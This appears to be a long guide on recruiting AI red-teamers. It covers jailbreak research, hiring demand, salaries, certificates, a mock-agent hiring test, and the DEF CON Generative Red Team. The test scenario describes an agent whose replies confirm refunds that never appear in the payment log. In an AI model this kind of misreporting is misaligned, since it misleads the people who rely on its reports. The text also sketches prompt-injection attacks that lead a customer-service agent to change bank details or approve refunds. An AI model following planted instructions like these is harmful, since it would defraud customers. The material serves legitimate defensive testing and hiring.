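Managers in this field often have an opinion about which background to hire and retrain. An interviewee in ITPro Today's *How AI and ML Are Changing Cybersecurity in the Enterprise* thinks it may be easier to teach cybersecurity to someone with the needed technical skill than the reverse. Sinha and colleagues, who work in security, would rather extend what security already has. Nobody appears to have tested either view by training both groups and comparing them on the same work.

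The best evidence concerns jailbreaks written in plain language. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) asked 92 participants to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and balanced the sample between low and high scores. In Inie and colleagues' summary, people without computing training or expertise in language models could jailbreak them effectively, though those who rated themselves higher tended to succeed more often. *Organization Matters* also cites a finding by Dominique and colleagues that prompt templates improved non-experts' performance. Newer models are harder to fool, so a beginner would probably do worse today. Expertise still helped in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where jailbreaks assembled by experts beat random combinations of the same techniques on every model, although on the two weakest models both approaches exploited much the same weaknesses.

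These results concern how much people knew about jailbreaking, and do not show whether a penetration tester learns it faster than a statistician. A fair comparison would also have to give everyone the same instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on AI red teaming and found that participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Its experiment used AI attackers and kept expertise fixed, but changing only the written instructions altered how often attacks succeeded. If one company's security people outperform another's data scientists, the reason could be that they had better instructions.

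There is less evidence on the harder tasks. Kakkad and colleagues built two hacking puzzles about poisoned training data, which university students found engaging. That is encouraging for teaching the idea of an attack, but it does not show that the students could then defend a working system. No comparable study covers teaching a data scientist to chain flaws across a web application, or teaching a penetration tester to fine-tune a large model. Both skills normally take years to acquire, so in the postings employers ask for whichever one the job uses most and treat the other as a bonus or something to learn later.

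Individual careers show that people do cross over:

- Daniel Jones has a doctorate in mathematics and worked as a data scientist in finance and pharmaceuticals before he joined Microsoft's AI red team, according to Microsoft's *Daniel Jones*, a staff profile.
- Amanda Minnich, also on that team, has a doctorate in computer science. SC Media's *Amanda Minnich* lists earlier jobs using machine learning to classify malware and, at Twitter, looking for foreign election interference.
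- Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, came from cognitive neuroscience, as The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025) reports.

Of the three, Jones comes closest to a data scientist who retrained. Minnich had worked for years where the two fields meet, so her case is better evidence about hiring from that overlap than about retraining. All three work for the same company and have experienced colleagues to learn from, and profiles leave out people who tried the same move and failed.

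Lucas's hiring guide, *AI Security Interviews*, offers a rule that fits this thin evidence. An organisation with strong machine learning staff and little security expertise should hire for security and accept some risk that the candidate's machine learning is weak. A security organisation without much AI depth should do the opposite. The new hire supplies the missing expertise and learns the rest from colleagues. This depends on colleagues having time to teach, and it works badly for a company with neither kind of expertise, which will have to pay for someone who already has both or bring in outside help.

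### Two teams of three

Suppose the retailer puts together a team of three to test its customer-service agent. Only one of them needs to work on it full time:

- The security engineer has a background in testing web applications and some practice with prompt injection. This person looks for routes from an incoming email to money or customer data.
- The data scientist who built the damage classifier spends about a day a week on the team, checking the claims used for retraining and working out whether a repair has really lowered an attack's success rate.
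- A fraud analyst from the payments department gives a few hours a week and knows how refund thieves behave.

An exercise might start with the analyst, who has seen thieves file many claims just under the $200 limit. The engineer uses this pattern to write emails with planted instructions, finds the flaw with the bank details, and changes the payment system to require confirmation from the customer. The data scientist decides how many repeat attacks the team needs before it can trust the fix. The retailer already employs the analyst and the data scientist, so by Lucas's rule it should hire the security engineer from outside if its own security staff have no time. It has little use for a specialist in training language models, because it cannot retrain the model it buys.

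Now take a frontier developer that has to find out, before release, whether a new model could help criminals with serious hacking and whether its safeguards would stop them. Its three people would all work full time:

- A machine learning engineer builds an agent around the model and tries to get the best performance out of it. If the agent is clumsy, the model will look safer than it is.
- A second machine learning specialist trains the classifiers that screen for misuse, and uses successful attacks to improve them.
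- A security researcher who has written real exploits judges whether the model's attacks would work outside the laboratory, and whether criminals could already do the same without it.

Two of these three come from machine learning, compared with one part-timer at the retailer. The developer can change the model, and much of what it needs to know is how capable the model is when someone skilled tries to draw out its abilities. If the question were about biological weapons, a biologist would replace the security researcher. None of the three would protect the model's weights from theft, so the developer also needs conventional security staff.

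## Estimating hiring demand and setting pay

The retailer will hire its security engineer from outside, so it needs to know how many other employers want similar candidates and what they offer. Published figures on demand seem to contradict each other. In 2026, one source counted AI security openings in the hundreds and another in the thousands. One found that the share of security postings asking for AI skills had doubled, while another found that it had fallen slightly. Most of these conflicts are smaller than they look because the sources counted different things. Few employers advertise for AI security specialists by title, but many more add AI to an ordinary security job. Companies that develop frontier models offer about twice as much pay as other employers, and sometimes more.

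### Openings under an AI security title

Estimates of demand based on counting job titles depend on how carefully someone reads the postings. In March 2026, Rob Lee, chief of research at SANS, reported more than 2,500 active postings for AI/ML security engineers on job platforms (SANS, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong*, 2026). In October, Geller reported that SANS's new tracker of open AI security roles showed employers looking for "hundreds" of specialists. The tracker covers a range of roles, so it should show more openings than a count of a single title.

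Demand probably did not collapse between March and October. Job platforms can list the same vacancy several times and leave advertisements up after the job is filled. Keyword searches also return unrelated postings that happen to contain the search terms. For its autumn guide, SANS (2026) read postings on employers' own career pages and application systems, which avoids duplicates and outdated advertisements but misses any employer SANS did not check. The true number of openings on a given day is therefore probably above the tracker's figure and below Lee's. SANS plans another snapshot for December 2026, and comparing it with the autumn one should show the trend better than comparing either with the March count.

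### Security postings that mention AI

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that AI skills appear in 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries, twice the share of a year earlier. Cisco published it for the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. Indeed searched postings for AI-related keywords and averaged the results from October 2025 to March 2026.

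CyberSN found about half that share in the United States, where 14.6% of security postings from January to September 2026 mentioned AI or machine learning, down half a percentage point from the same months of 2025. It counted 235,786 security postings overall, 26.4% fewer than a year earlier, whereas the consortium reported 9.5% growth in security hiring across the G7.

Geography alone is unlikely to explain the gap in AI mentions. If the United States supplied half of the G7 postings and AI appeared in 14.6% of those, it would have to appear in about 42% of postings in the other six countries to bring the average up to 28.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from different keyword lists. The two sources also draw on different sets of postings, and CyberSN's includes jobs selling security products or teaching security.

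Timing also doesn't explain why one source found growth and the other a decline. CyberSN's annual totals imply 72,146 American postings in the last three months of 2025, down 23% from 93,227 a year earlier, and the consortium found growth over a period that includes those months. Either hiring outside the United States grew quickly enough to outweigh an American decline, or Indeed and CyberSN's supplier collect quite different postings.

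The American decline also looks worse than it is because 2025 was an unusually busy year. Postings in 2026 were down only 3.7% from the first nine months of 2024. The average share of postings mentioning AI slipped, but the share was 20.0% in September, the latest month. An employer who wants to follow demand should track one source for its own country over several years.

Both percentages cover AI skills of every kind, so neither is a count of AI security jobs. Cisco's report also covers a narrower group, security postings tagged as involving AI agents. Employers asked for Python automation in 55% of these postings, securing AI models in 42% and AI red-teaming in 27%.

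### Employers who say they have hired specialists

Job postings miss some of the people doing this work because an employer that retrains its own staff may never advertise, but a survey can include them. SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) surveyed 947 security leaders and human resources staff. When asked which AI-related security roles their organisations had newly created or filled, 23% named AI red team specialists, 32% named AI security engineers and 34% named AI/ML security specialists.

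These percentages are hard to take literally. SANS describes them as shares of the organisations that were adding roles, but 28% of that group answered "none", so it evidently includes organisations that added nothing. "Created or filled" also covers posts that are still empty. The figures for the nine listed roles add up to 234%, so the 72% of organisations with any such role had more than three kinds each on average. Few organisations outside the largest technology companies would employ that many kinds of AI security specialist, so many respondents probably ticked several boxes for one person, or for duties shared among an existing team.

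The 23% is better read as the share of these organisations where AI red-teaming is part of somebody's job. Even that share may be too high for employers in general, because people who answer a survey from a security training company probably pay more attention to such roles than most people do. More than half of the respondents were in North America.

### Growth from a small base

AI safety job postings on LinkedIn rose 91% in twelve months, according to a Ukrainian news story, *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026). It attributes the figure to LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, at the company's Talent Connect conference. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) confirms that Shapero spoke there, but quotes him on a different subject, the "sea of applicants" who now look alike to recruiters. The 91%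 figure is therefore a second-hand report of a remark on stage and deserves less weight than a published count.

Even if the figure is exact, it could describe a rise from 100 postings to 191 or from 10,000 to 19,100, and InternetUA doesn't give the counts. Its description of AI safety covers technical researchers, engineers who reduce risks, analysts and policy specialists. One of its examples is an analyst who enforces child safety rules, so some of the growth presumably comes from trust-and-safety jobs that don't involve attacking models.

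Job postings in forensics, the investigation of systems after something has gone wrong, show how unstable such percentages are. InternetUA reports that LinkedIn postings for AI forensic analysts rose 169% in a year. Cisco's report gives 453% for the related title of digital forensics analyst, the fastest growth of any security role it covers. But Cisco found only 150 to 200 forensics postings that listed AI skills in each six-month period across the G7, so it treats the result as an early signal. With so few openings, one large employer can double the total by opening a new office.

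For comparison, InternetUA cites a US government projection that the number of information security analysts will grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, or about 2% a year. That projection covers total employment in a large occupation, which grows far more slowly than job postings for a new one.

The figures can all be roughly right because they are useful for different decisions:

| Source | Figure | What it can tell an employer |
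|---|---|---|
| Geller, on the SANS tracker | Hundreds of openings, autumn 2026 | Roughly how many rivals are advertising for a specialist |
| SANS | Over 2,500 postings, March 2026 | How many results a job seeker gets, duplicates included |
| Cisco | 28.5% of G7 security postings, up from 14.2% | Whether ordinary security staff will need AI skills |
| CyberSN | 14.6% of US security postings, down from 15.1% | The same, for the United States alone |
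| SANS | 23% of organisations surveyed | Whether other organisations assign AI red-teaming to someone |
| InternetUA | 91% growth in AI safety postings | The direction of demand, but not its size |

### From 235,786 postings to a few hundred

CyberSN's data allow a rough estimate for offensive work, the part of security that includes red-teaming. It made up 4.6% of American security postings in the first nine months of 2026, and 23.3% of those offensive postings mentioned AI:

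- 235,786 × 0.046 ≈ 10,850 offensive postings
- 10,850 × 0.233 ≈ 2,500 offensive postings that mention AI

That is about 280 a month for the whole country. The nine-month total matches Lee's count of AI/ML security engineers only by coincidence, because Lee counted postings open at one time under a single title, while this total covers postings under several titles. Comparing the two requires accounting for how long postings stay open. If the average is two months, about 560 of the offensive postings would be open on any given day, which is much closer to SANS's "hundreds".

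Only some of the 2,500 postings are for AI red-teaming jobs. CyberSN's offensive category also includes penetration testers and application security engineers, who look for flaws in a company's software. A posting may mention AI because the tester will use it to write reports, or because the employer describes itself as an AI company. If one in five postings involved attacking AI systems, which is a guess, there would have been about 500 of them in nine months. Counting them in a sample of 100 postings would give a better estimate.

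The calculation also misses some jobs. Anthropic's researchers who study models' hacking abilities might be listed under research, and a biologist who red-teams a model to see whether it will help with weapons may not appear in security data at all. But few companies develop frontier models, so these omissions probably change the national total less than the loose use of the word "AI" does.

The share of offensive postings that mention AI rose from 18.5% to 23.3% in a year, but the total number of offensive postings was shrinking, so the higher share doesn't show that there were more such jobs. If offensive work was 4.6% of postings in 2025, as it was in 2023 and 2026, then about 2,700 offensive postings mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2025. The number would have fallen slightly while the share rose by about a quarter.

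Postings for ordinary offensive security jobs fell between the second and third quarters of 2026, by 26.6% for penetration testers and 12.4% for red teamers, although July is usually a busy month for security hiring. Postings for application security engineers rose by 9.9%. The drop in penetration testing postings is mildly good news for the retailer because some testers may now be more willing to move into AI work, though fewer postings do not prove that more testers are looking for jobs.

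Contract work also accounted for 9.7% of offensive postings, up from about 5% a year earlier, so the 2,500 includes some temporary jobs.

### Openings for beginners

CyberSN classed 10.4% of offensive security postings as entry-level. If the same proportion held for those that mention AI, there would have been about 260 entry-level openings across the United States in nine months. The real number is probably lower, since employers such as Anthropic want AI testers with a record of finding flaws.

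Governance, risk and compliance, the work of setting security rules and checking that a company follows them, is easier to enter. It had about 6,900 postings that mentioned AI, and 24.1% of all its postings were entry-level. If the same share of the AI postings were entry-level, about 1,700 were open to beginners, more than six times as many as in offensive work. Someone who wants to red-team AI systems could reasonably start in governance and practise attacks in their own time, though this is a less direct route than a junior testing job.

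Employers may come to regret hiring so few juniors. In Cisco's report, 53% of 8,000 surveyed security leaders named securing complex, autonomous AI systems as the most important skill for entry-level staff in 2030. Someone will have to teach them this skill, but most employers currently compete for the same few people who already have it.

### What employers pay

Anthropic offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year for an engineer who red-teams its products, and $320,000 to $850,000 for a cyber researcher on its Frontier Red Team. The second range is wider because the posting covers several levels of seniority, up to people who would set the research strategy and be responsible for the technical plan, so its midpoint of $585,000 doesn't represent a typical salary. OpenAI has advertised about $293,000 to $445,000 for comparable work.

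Both of Anthropic's ranges are for annual salary. The postings list no share grants, but the benefits include matching for employees' donations of equity, which suggests that staff hold shares. An employer competing with these offers should assume the total package is worth more than the advertised figure, and an applicant should ask for the value of any shares separately from the salary.

Safety jobs further from security pay less, even at the same company. InternetUA gives the top of the range for four of them:

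- OpenAI pays a data scientist on its safety team up to $325,000.
- Anthropic pays an analyst who enforces its usage rules, including those on child safety, up to $285,000.
- Google pays a strategist for child and family safety policy up to $239,000, plus shares and a yearly bonus of up to 20%.
- Meta pays a programme manager who works on governance and risk up to $209,000, before bonuses and shares.

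Anthropic's maximum pay for the enforcement analyst is $35,000 below its minimum for a red teamer. An article that quotes "AI safety salaries" may be describing either job. Pay figures also depend heavily on whether they include bonuses and shares. The maximum bonus would raise the Google figure to about $287,000 before any shares.

Outside the big AI developers, the best available figure is SANS's average of about $185,000 for AI security engineers, which ITPro reported. SANS also found salaries of $130,000 to $175,000 for specialists in defending against deepfakes. An average is a poor guide for a retailer because a few very high salaries can pull it up. If nine companies pay $165,000 and one AI laboratory pays $365,000, the average is $185,000 but the median is $165,000.

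Government testing institutes and small firms that sell red-teaming also recruit from this group. Their salaries are hard to compare with a technology company's because a government job often has a better pension and no shares, while a small private firm may offer shares that staff cannot yet sell. An employer that keeps losing candidates to either should look up the salaries in their current job advertisements and compare whole packages. Freelancers who charge by the hour or earn a fee for each flaw they find are a separate market.

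### The 14.9% premium for AI skills

From October 2025 to March 2026, American security postings that asked for AI skills advertised a median salary 14.9% above the median for all security postings, according to figures from the labour-data company Lightcast in Cisco's report. The report concludes that employers "do pay more when a posting asks for AI skills". This is true of the postings as a group, but it doesn't mean that a security engineer who learns about AI will earn 14.9% more, or that an employer should add 14.9% to an existing salary.

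The two groups of postings may differ in much besides AI, including seniority. In a hypothetical market, every junior earns $100,000 and every senior $180,000, with or without AI skills. If 65% of the postings that mention AI are for seniors, compared with 40% of all postings, the average salary is $152,000 for postings that mention AI and $132,000 for all postings. That 15% gap is due entirely to seniority. Location could have the same effect, since many AI companies are in expensive cities.

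Another flaw has the opposite effect. The comparison group contains all security postings, including those that ask for AI skills, so the gap between postings with and without those skills must be wider than 14.9%. Without the underlying data, readers can't tell which error is larger.

In a more extreme example of this problem, LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that the typical American AI posting listed about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for a non-AI role. Non-AI roles include shop assistants and receptionists as well as engineers, so the gap of about $97,000 doesn't measure how much a worker could gain by learning to use AI. The 14.9% figure can be misread in the same way, though the mistake would be milder.

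A fair test would compare pay in postings with the same title, seniority, city and type of employer, some with AI duties and some without. Large employers could also check whether their staff who took on AI work received larger raises than colleagues who started on the same pay.

### Setting a salary band

The retailer can set its band mainly from the pay of people who do similar work nearby. The salaries in this example are invented.

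1. **Start with existing staff.** The closest match is the retailer's application security engineers, whose median base salary is $150,000. A new colleague with similar experience should not earn much more unless the company can explain why.

2. **Read current postings.** The retailer finds 12 postings from shops, banks and software companies in its region, choosing them by duties because the titles vary so much. For each it writes down the date, location, seniority and salary range, and whether the range includes bonuses or shares. It leaves out frontier developers, whose pay it cannot match.

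3. **Find the middle.** After removing bonuses and shares, the retailer takes the midpoint of each range. The median of the 12 midpoints is $166,000. If one posting covers everyone from juniors to team leaders, as Anthropic's cyber posting does, its midpoint means little and the retailer should drop it.

4. **Check the gap.** Adding the 14.9% premium to the $150,000 paid to existing staff would give about $172,000, so $166,000 looks plausible. The retailer should not add the premium to the $166,000, because the 12 postings already involve AI work and their salaries already reflect whatever it is worth.

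5. **Set the ends.** A margin of about 10% either side gives a band of $150,000 to $182,000. The bottom is for a good web tester who has only practised prompt injection on training exercises. Someone who has tested working agents for another company would start near the middle. The top is for a person who could also teach the existing engineers, since the retailer has nobody else to do it.

The retailer should also ask whether the job is worth the money. A salary of $166,000 equals 830 fraudulent refunds of $200. At a success rate of 0.5%, thieves would have to send 166,000 malicious emails to steal that much, and the payments department would surely notice long before then, so refund fraud alone does not justify a full-time specialist. The case for hiring one depends more on protecting customer data and on flaws such as the one that let the agent change a customer's bank details, where a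 single successful attack could cost far more than $200. If those risks are also small, the retailer could spend less by training one of its existing engineers.

Existing staff will probably find out about the pay band, particularly if the retailer publishes it. If the application security engineers will share the AI testing, they will expect the higher pay too, and the budget has to allow for that. One of them may also apply for the job, and hiring that person would leave the retailer with an ordinary security vacancy, which is easier to fill.

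The number of applications is a poor guide to whether the pay band is right. Shapero told the Wall Street Journal, as Burleigh reports, that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic, and AI tools make it easy to tailor each one. A better sign is how many people who pass the technical test accept an offer. If two strong candidates in a row turn the job down over money, the band is probably too low for the experience the retailer wants, and the retailer should raise the pay or ask for less experience.

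The retailer should not wait too long to make that choice. In SANS's survey, 55% of senior security hires took six months or longer, and the agent would keep reading strangers' emails and paying refunds during the search. The retailer might set a date, say three months after advertising, to either change the offer or bring in outside testers while it keeps looking.

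## Judging candidates, courses and certificates

The retailer has a job definition and a salary band, but it still has to work out which applicants can do the job. Conversation alone won't show this, because anyone who has read a few articles can talk sensibly about prompt injection. The retailer can also look at an applicant's published work, competition results, degrees, certificates and performance on a practical test. No published study appears to compare these signals for AI red-teaming, so an employer has to judge each one by how closely it resembles the work.

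### Published work, competitions and degrees

Anthropic's job posting for a Safeguards red team engineer lists a public record as a minimum qualification, which can include blog posts as well as reports of flaws. Anthropic also asks for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience, but the posting names no certificate.

Published work lets an employer see how someone reasons and writes. It is less useful for screening people out, since a tester who has spent five years at a bank may have signed away the right to publish. Such applicants can still describe a finding with the client's details removed. Because many reports have several authors, applicants who have published should explain one of their reports in person, including what they tried first and how often the attack worked.

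Competition results show persistence and technical skill. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Unlike testers of real products, they know that a flaw exists and what counts as success. Few contests score a written report. In the SANS survey, 31% of organisations used such contests or similar simulated exercises to check skills, and 28% used portfolios of past projects.

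A degree is some evidence of knowledge, which helps in security work. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) measured how accurately people assessed software vulnerabilities and found that those who knew more about information security did better. But professionals with the same specialism had different mixes of skills and did well on different parts of the assessment. An employer therefore can't infer from an MSc in cybersecurity that an applicant is good at the particular task the job requires.

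### What the main certificates examine

The certificates that focus on attacking AI systems are very new. *Careers in Offensive AI Security* (2026), a February blog post by the training company OffSec, described the company's certificate as still in development. OffSec now sells it as OSAI+, with a course that starts at $1,749, according to its *AI-300* page. Candidates attack a simulated company's AI systems under supervision. They have 23 hours and 45 minutes for the attack and up to another 24 hours to submit a report, according to Digicomp, a reseller.

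The SANS Institute sells two courses whose numbers are easy to confuse. *SEC536* teaches people to attack AI systems through prompt injection, poisoned documents and hijacked agents. *SEC535* mostly teaches them to use AI to attack ordinary targets, by writing phishing emails, cloning voices and generating malware. Only SEC536 matches the retailer's job. An applicant with the SEC535 certificate may know a lot about deepfakes but little about how to stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's email.

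Hack The Box, a hacking practice site, developed its AI red teamer path with Google. Its *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced the exam for the path in April. Candidates spend seven days assessing a simulated company and must write a report of commercial standard to pass, according to *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. Individuals get the path and an exam voucher through the site's Silver Annual subscription. They can also buy the path with "cubes", the site's credits. ch3ngo's *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* put the price at about 970 cubes, of which the learner earns back 210.

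| Certificate | Subject | Preparation | Exam | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI+, from OffSec | Attacking AI applications, agents and infrastructure | 50 to 100 hours | Almost 24 hours of attacks, then a report | On sale |
| GAIPT, from GIAC | Attacking AI applications and agents | SEC536: three days, or 18 hours self-paced; 15 labs | Supervised, with tasks in a working lab | Presale with a course only; general sale from 9 February 2027 |
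| GOAA, from GIAC | Using AI to attack other systems | SEC535: three days, or 18 hours self-paced; 14 labs | 56 questions in two hours, including lab tasks; 67% to pass | On sale |
| COAE, from Hack The Box | Attacking models, training data and AI applications | 12 modules | Seven days of attacks, with a report | On sale since April 2026 |

A rival course, EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, covers much the same attacks in ten modules. Fast Lane's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* offers a year's access to the online version for $2,199. Buyers comparing prices should check whether the exam is included, since AWS Marketplace, for instance, sells SEC535 without it. The labs for SEC536 and for OffSec's course don't run on recent Macs.

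The OffSec and Hack The Box exams look most like the job, because candidates have to find a route through a whole system and then write it up. But outsiders can't easily check how hard the exams are. Billieres, who wrote about preparing for the Hack The Box exam, left out its scenarios to comply with the company's rules. Certificate holders are free to share reports on their own practice systems, so an employer could ask for one.

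These exams are so recent that employers can infer almost nothing about an experienced tester from the lack of a certificate. An advertisement that required GAIPT today would exclude nearly everyone qualified for the job.

### Do certificates predict good work?

Sellers say their certificates identify qualified candidates. *SANS Institute and GIAC Launch AI-Focused Cybersecurity Certifications* promises employers "a clear signal of readiness", and Hack The Box says its exam "separates the curious from the experts". Neither announcement gives data on how certificate holders later perform.

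The surveys mostly measure opinion. ISC2 (2026), which sells certificates, questioned 1,533 security professionals in six countries, and many reported that certificates had improved their performance at work. All respondents held at least one certificate, so the survey has no comparison group. People who have paid for an exam and studied for months also have some reason to think it was worthwhile. In the survey report, *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (2026), 67% called their vendor-neutral certificates "very impactful" on their careers, and 68% said the same of hands-on experience. A certificate can help a career by getting someone past a recruiter, even if it doesn't make them better at the job.

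Researchers sometimes rely on the same kind of evidence. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists its human testers' certificates and argues that they are reliable indicators of competence because employers prefer certified people and pay them more. This shows that employers trust certificates, but not that they are right to. NIST is more cautious. A discussion paper from its NICE programme treats degrees and certificates that measure people's ability to do the framework's tasks as a goal still to be reached.

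In the SANS survey, 55% of organisations counted technical capability among their main hiring criteria, while 21% counted certificates and 17% counted degrees. SANS announced that certificates had overtaken degrees as the top hiring signal, but it compared the 17% with the 64% of organisations that use certificates to validate skills, a figure from a different question.

A certificate can still be useful for other reasons. In the same survey, 37% of organisations said certification mattered for client requirements and 33% said it mattered for audits. A consultancy that sells red-teaming may need certified staff to win contracts, but the retailer has no such clients, so it can treat a relevant certificate as a small plus.

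### What a newcomer should do first

SANS expects SEC536 students to be comfortable with web APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data, and to know the basics of web security. It calls a machine learning background helpful but not required. These expectations are a reasonable guide to what to learn first, even for someone who never takes the course. SANS also recommends taking two of its other courses beforehand, but that advice is partly a sales pitch.

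OffSec, which also sells a course, recommends building an AI system, breaking it, and practising attacks that run through the whole workflow. Following this advice costs almost nothing. A beginner could connect a model to a test mailbox and a pretend payment tool, then try to steal from it by email. Microsoft offers free red-teaming practice labs and an open-source attack tool called PyRIT, while NVIDIA maintains garak, a free scanner for language models. A careful write-up of what worked, how often, and which fix held would begin the public record that Anthropic asks for and give an interviewer something specific to ask about. Paying for an exam makes more sense later, preferably with an employer's money. About half of the organisations in the SANS survey reimburse exam fees.

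People drawn to research can apply for a fellowship such as MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports them for a few months while they work on a project with an experienced researcher. Fellows leave with a piece of research and a reference from that researcher, which a frontier developer will value more than a retailer will. Fellows often go on to good jobs, but they had already passed a competitive selection, so it's hard to know how much the fellowship itself contributed.

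### Retraining existing staff

Many people enter the field without changing employer. The Linux Foundation (2026), which sells training, found that 57% of organisations respond to gaps in technical skills by training their own staff, compared with 49% that hire from outside. It also found that 57% reported a gap in AI security.

Only 38% of organisations in the SANS survey provided comprehensive AI security training, with 20% giving it to all staff and 18% limiting it to the security team. The share that teaches anyone to attack an AI system is probably lower, since training for all staff is more likely to cover what they may paste into a chatbot.

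Asked what gets in the way of training, 60% of organisations named lack of time and 54% named budget. The two are connected because study time costs money. On the retailer's figures, an application security engineer on $150,000 earns about $72 an hour, so 100 hours of study, the top of OffSec's range, costs about $7,200 in salary, roughly four times the starting price of the course. One day a week for three months would provide those hours, but only if the engineer's manager takes other work away.

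### A half-day test for the retailer

Psychologists have found in other occupations that work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, predict later performance moderately well. AI red-teaming lends itself to such a test because a mock agent is cheap to build. The retailer copies its customer-service agent, fills it with invented customers, and connects it to a payment system that records refunds without paying them. It then makes sure that the copy has three faults:

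- The payment system accepts refunds above $200, because the limit exists only in the agent's written instructions.
- An email with a planted instruction can sometimes get the agent to change a customer's bank details.
- The agent's replies sometimes confirm refunds that do not appear in the payment log.

The third is a real fault but also partly a trap, because a candidate who reports it as theft hasn't checked whether any money moved.

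Candidates spend the first half hour reading a description of the system and writing a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they would want and which routes to try first. They then have two hours to test the agent, using a script that resets it and sends the same email as many times as they like. After a short break, they take 45 minutes to write one page for the engineers and one paragraph for the head of customer service. In the last half hour, two assessors ask about the findings and show the candidate a proposed repair.

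| Part | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | Ranks plausible attackers and routes by likely loss, and explains what to leave untested |
| Successful attacks | 25 | Reaches money or customer data by two separate routes, confirmed in the logs |
| Reproducibility | 20 | Gives the exact email, the settings, and the numbers of tries and successes |
| Reporting | 20 | Engineers can act on the page, and a manager can understand the paragraph |
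| Repair | 15 | Puts the limit in the payment system and says how to retest it |

The assessors should rerun the attacks with enough tries to be fair. Suppose a candidate reports 3 successes in 40 attempts, or 7.5%. If that is the true rate, an assessor who tries 20 times has a 21% chance of seeing no successes (0.925²⁰) and might wrongly conclude that the candidate made up the result. With 40 tries, the chance falls to about 4%. A good candidate will also mention that 3 in 40 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

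Every candidate should get the same written instructions, since Feffer and colleagues found that wording alone can change how often attacks succeed. Candidates should also have the same AI tools, because the engineer will use such tools in the job. The discussion at the end will show whether a candidate understands what the tools produced. The retailer should try the test on its own application security engineers before inviting anyone. If none of them finds a fault in two hours, the test is too hard. Half a day is a lot to ask of applicants, so the retailer should keep the test for finalists and pay them for their time.

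In an invented example, one finalist breaks the agent in four ways and earns all 25 points for attacks, but saves only screenshots, doesn't count failed attempts and suggests telling the agent more firmly to obey the limit. This finalist gets 5 points for the threat model, 4 for reproducibility, 8 for reporting and 2 for the repair, for a total of 44. A second finalist finds only the bank-details flaw, which earns 13 points, but predicted it in the threat model, measured its success rate and proposed that customers confirm any change. This finalist gets 17 points for the threat model, 18 for reproducibility, 17 for reporting and 12 for the repair, for a total of 77.

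The retailer should hire the second candidate, because its engineers can fix what that person finds and check that the fix works. A larger team that already has careful testers might prefer the first and teach them to keep records. In either case, the sheet needs a minimum score for attacks, say 10 points, because someone could otherwise reach 75 by planning and writing well without breaking the agent.

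## Finding people through hacker communities and conferences

The retailer's half-day test can rank finalists, but the retailer still has to find applicants. Many people who are good at attacking models will never look at a retailer's careers page, and some are known only by a username. They meet at hacker conferences, at academic workshops and in online groups, and they earn recognition for different things in each.

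Companies were slow to start hiring from hacker communities and conferences. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this history in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. In the 1980s the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals. By the late 1990s some hackers were publishing flaws on open mailing lists to pressure companies into fixing them, and in 1998 the US Senate invited the hacker collective L0pht to testify about security. Some hackers then took security jobs, and others freelanced or founded consultancies. A few did legitimate work by day and hacked illegally on the side.

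### The AI Village at DEF CON

DEF CON, a hacker conference held every summer in Las Vegas, contains "villages", areas devoted to one subject. One of these, the AI Village, has a list of *Events* that goes back to 2018. Most of its early members built machine learning models to detect malware, spam or intrusions. Its founder, Sven Cattell, recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* that people there often complained that academic papers on AI security assumed unrealistic attackers. By 2022 a growing number of machine learning people were learning security, but few people in security knew machine learning.

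That summer Cattell set up two image generators at a demonstration table and let visitors try to break them. One visitor typed "good nurses" and got not-safe-for-work images. OpenAI's first AI red teamer was at the conference, and Cattell also talked to a researcher who had red-teamed the image generator Stable Diffusion before its release. Both thought DEF CON's crowd would be good at testing such models, so the village began planning a large public event.

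The plan nearly failed. A few AI companies were interested until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and users began posting its failures online. The companies' lawyers and communications staff expected the village to cause more of the same trouble, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a group that promotes wider access to AI, revived the idea with a trial at the SXSW festival in March. The White House's science office liked it, and with that support the companies came back. In return, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to wait six months before disclosing the findings.

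### The 2023 Generative Red Team

SeedAI, the AI Village and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the generative AI hacking challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as model suppliers. Scale AI built the testing platform. Each participant had 50 minutes on a secured laptop with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*.

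The event was a capture-the-flag contest with 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting the model to make an arithmetic mistake or invent a law. Participants submitted conversations they thought had succeeded, and graders awarded points. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The slides give 45%, perhaps because some submissions were never graded. The top three participants each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

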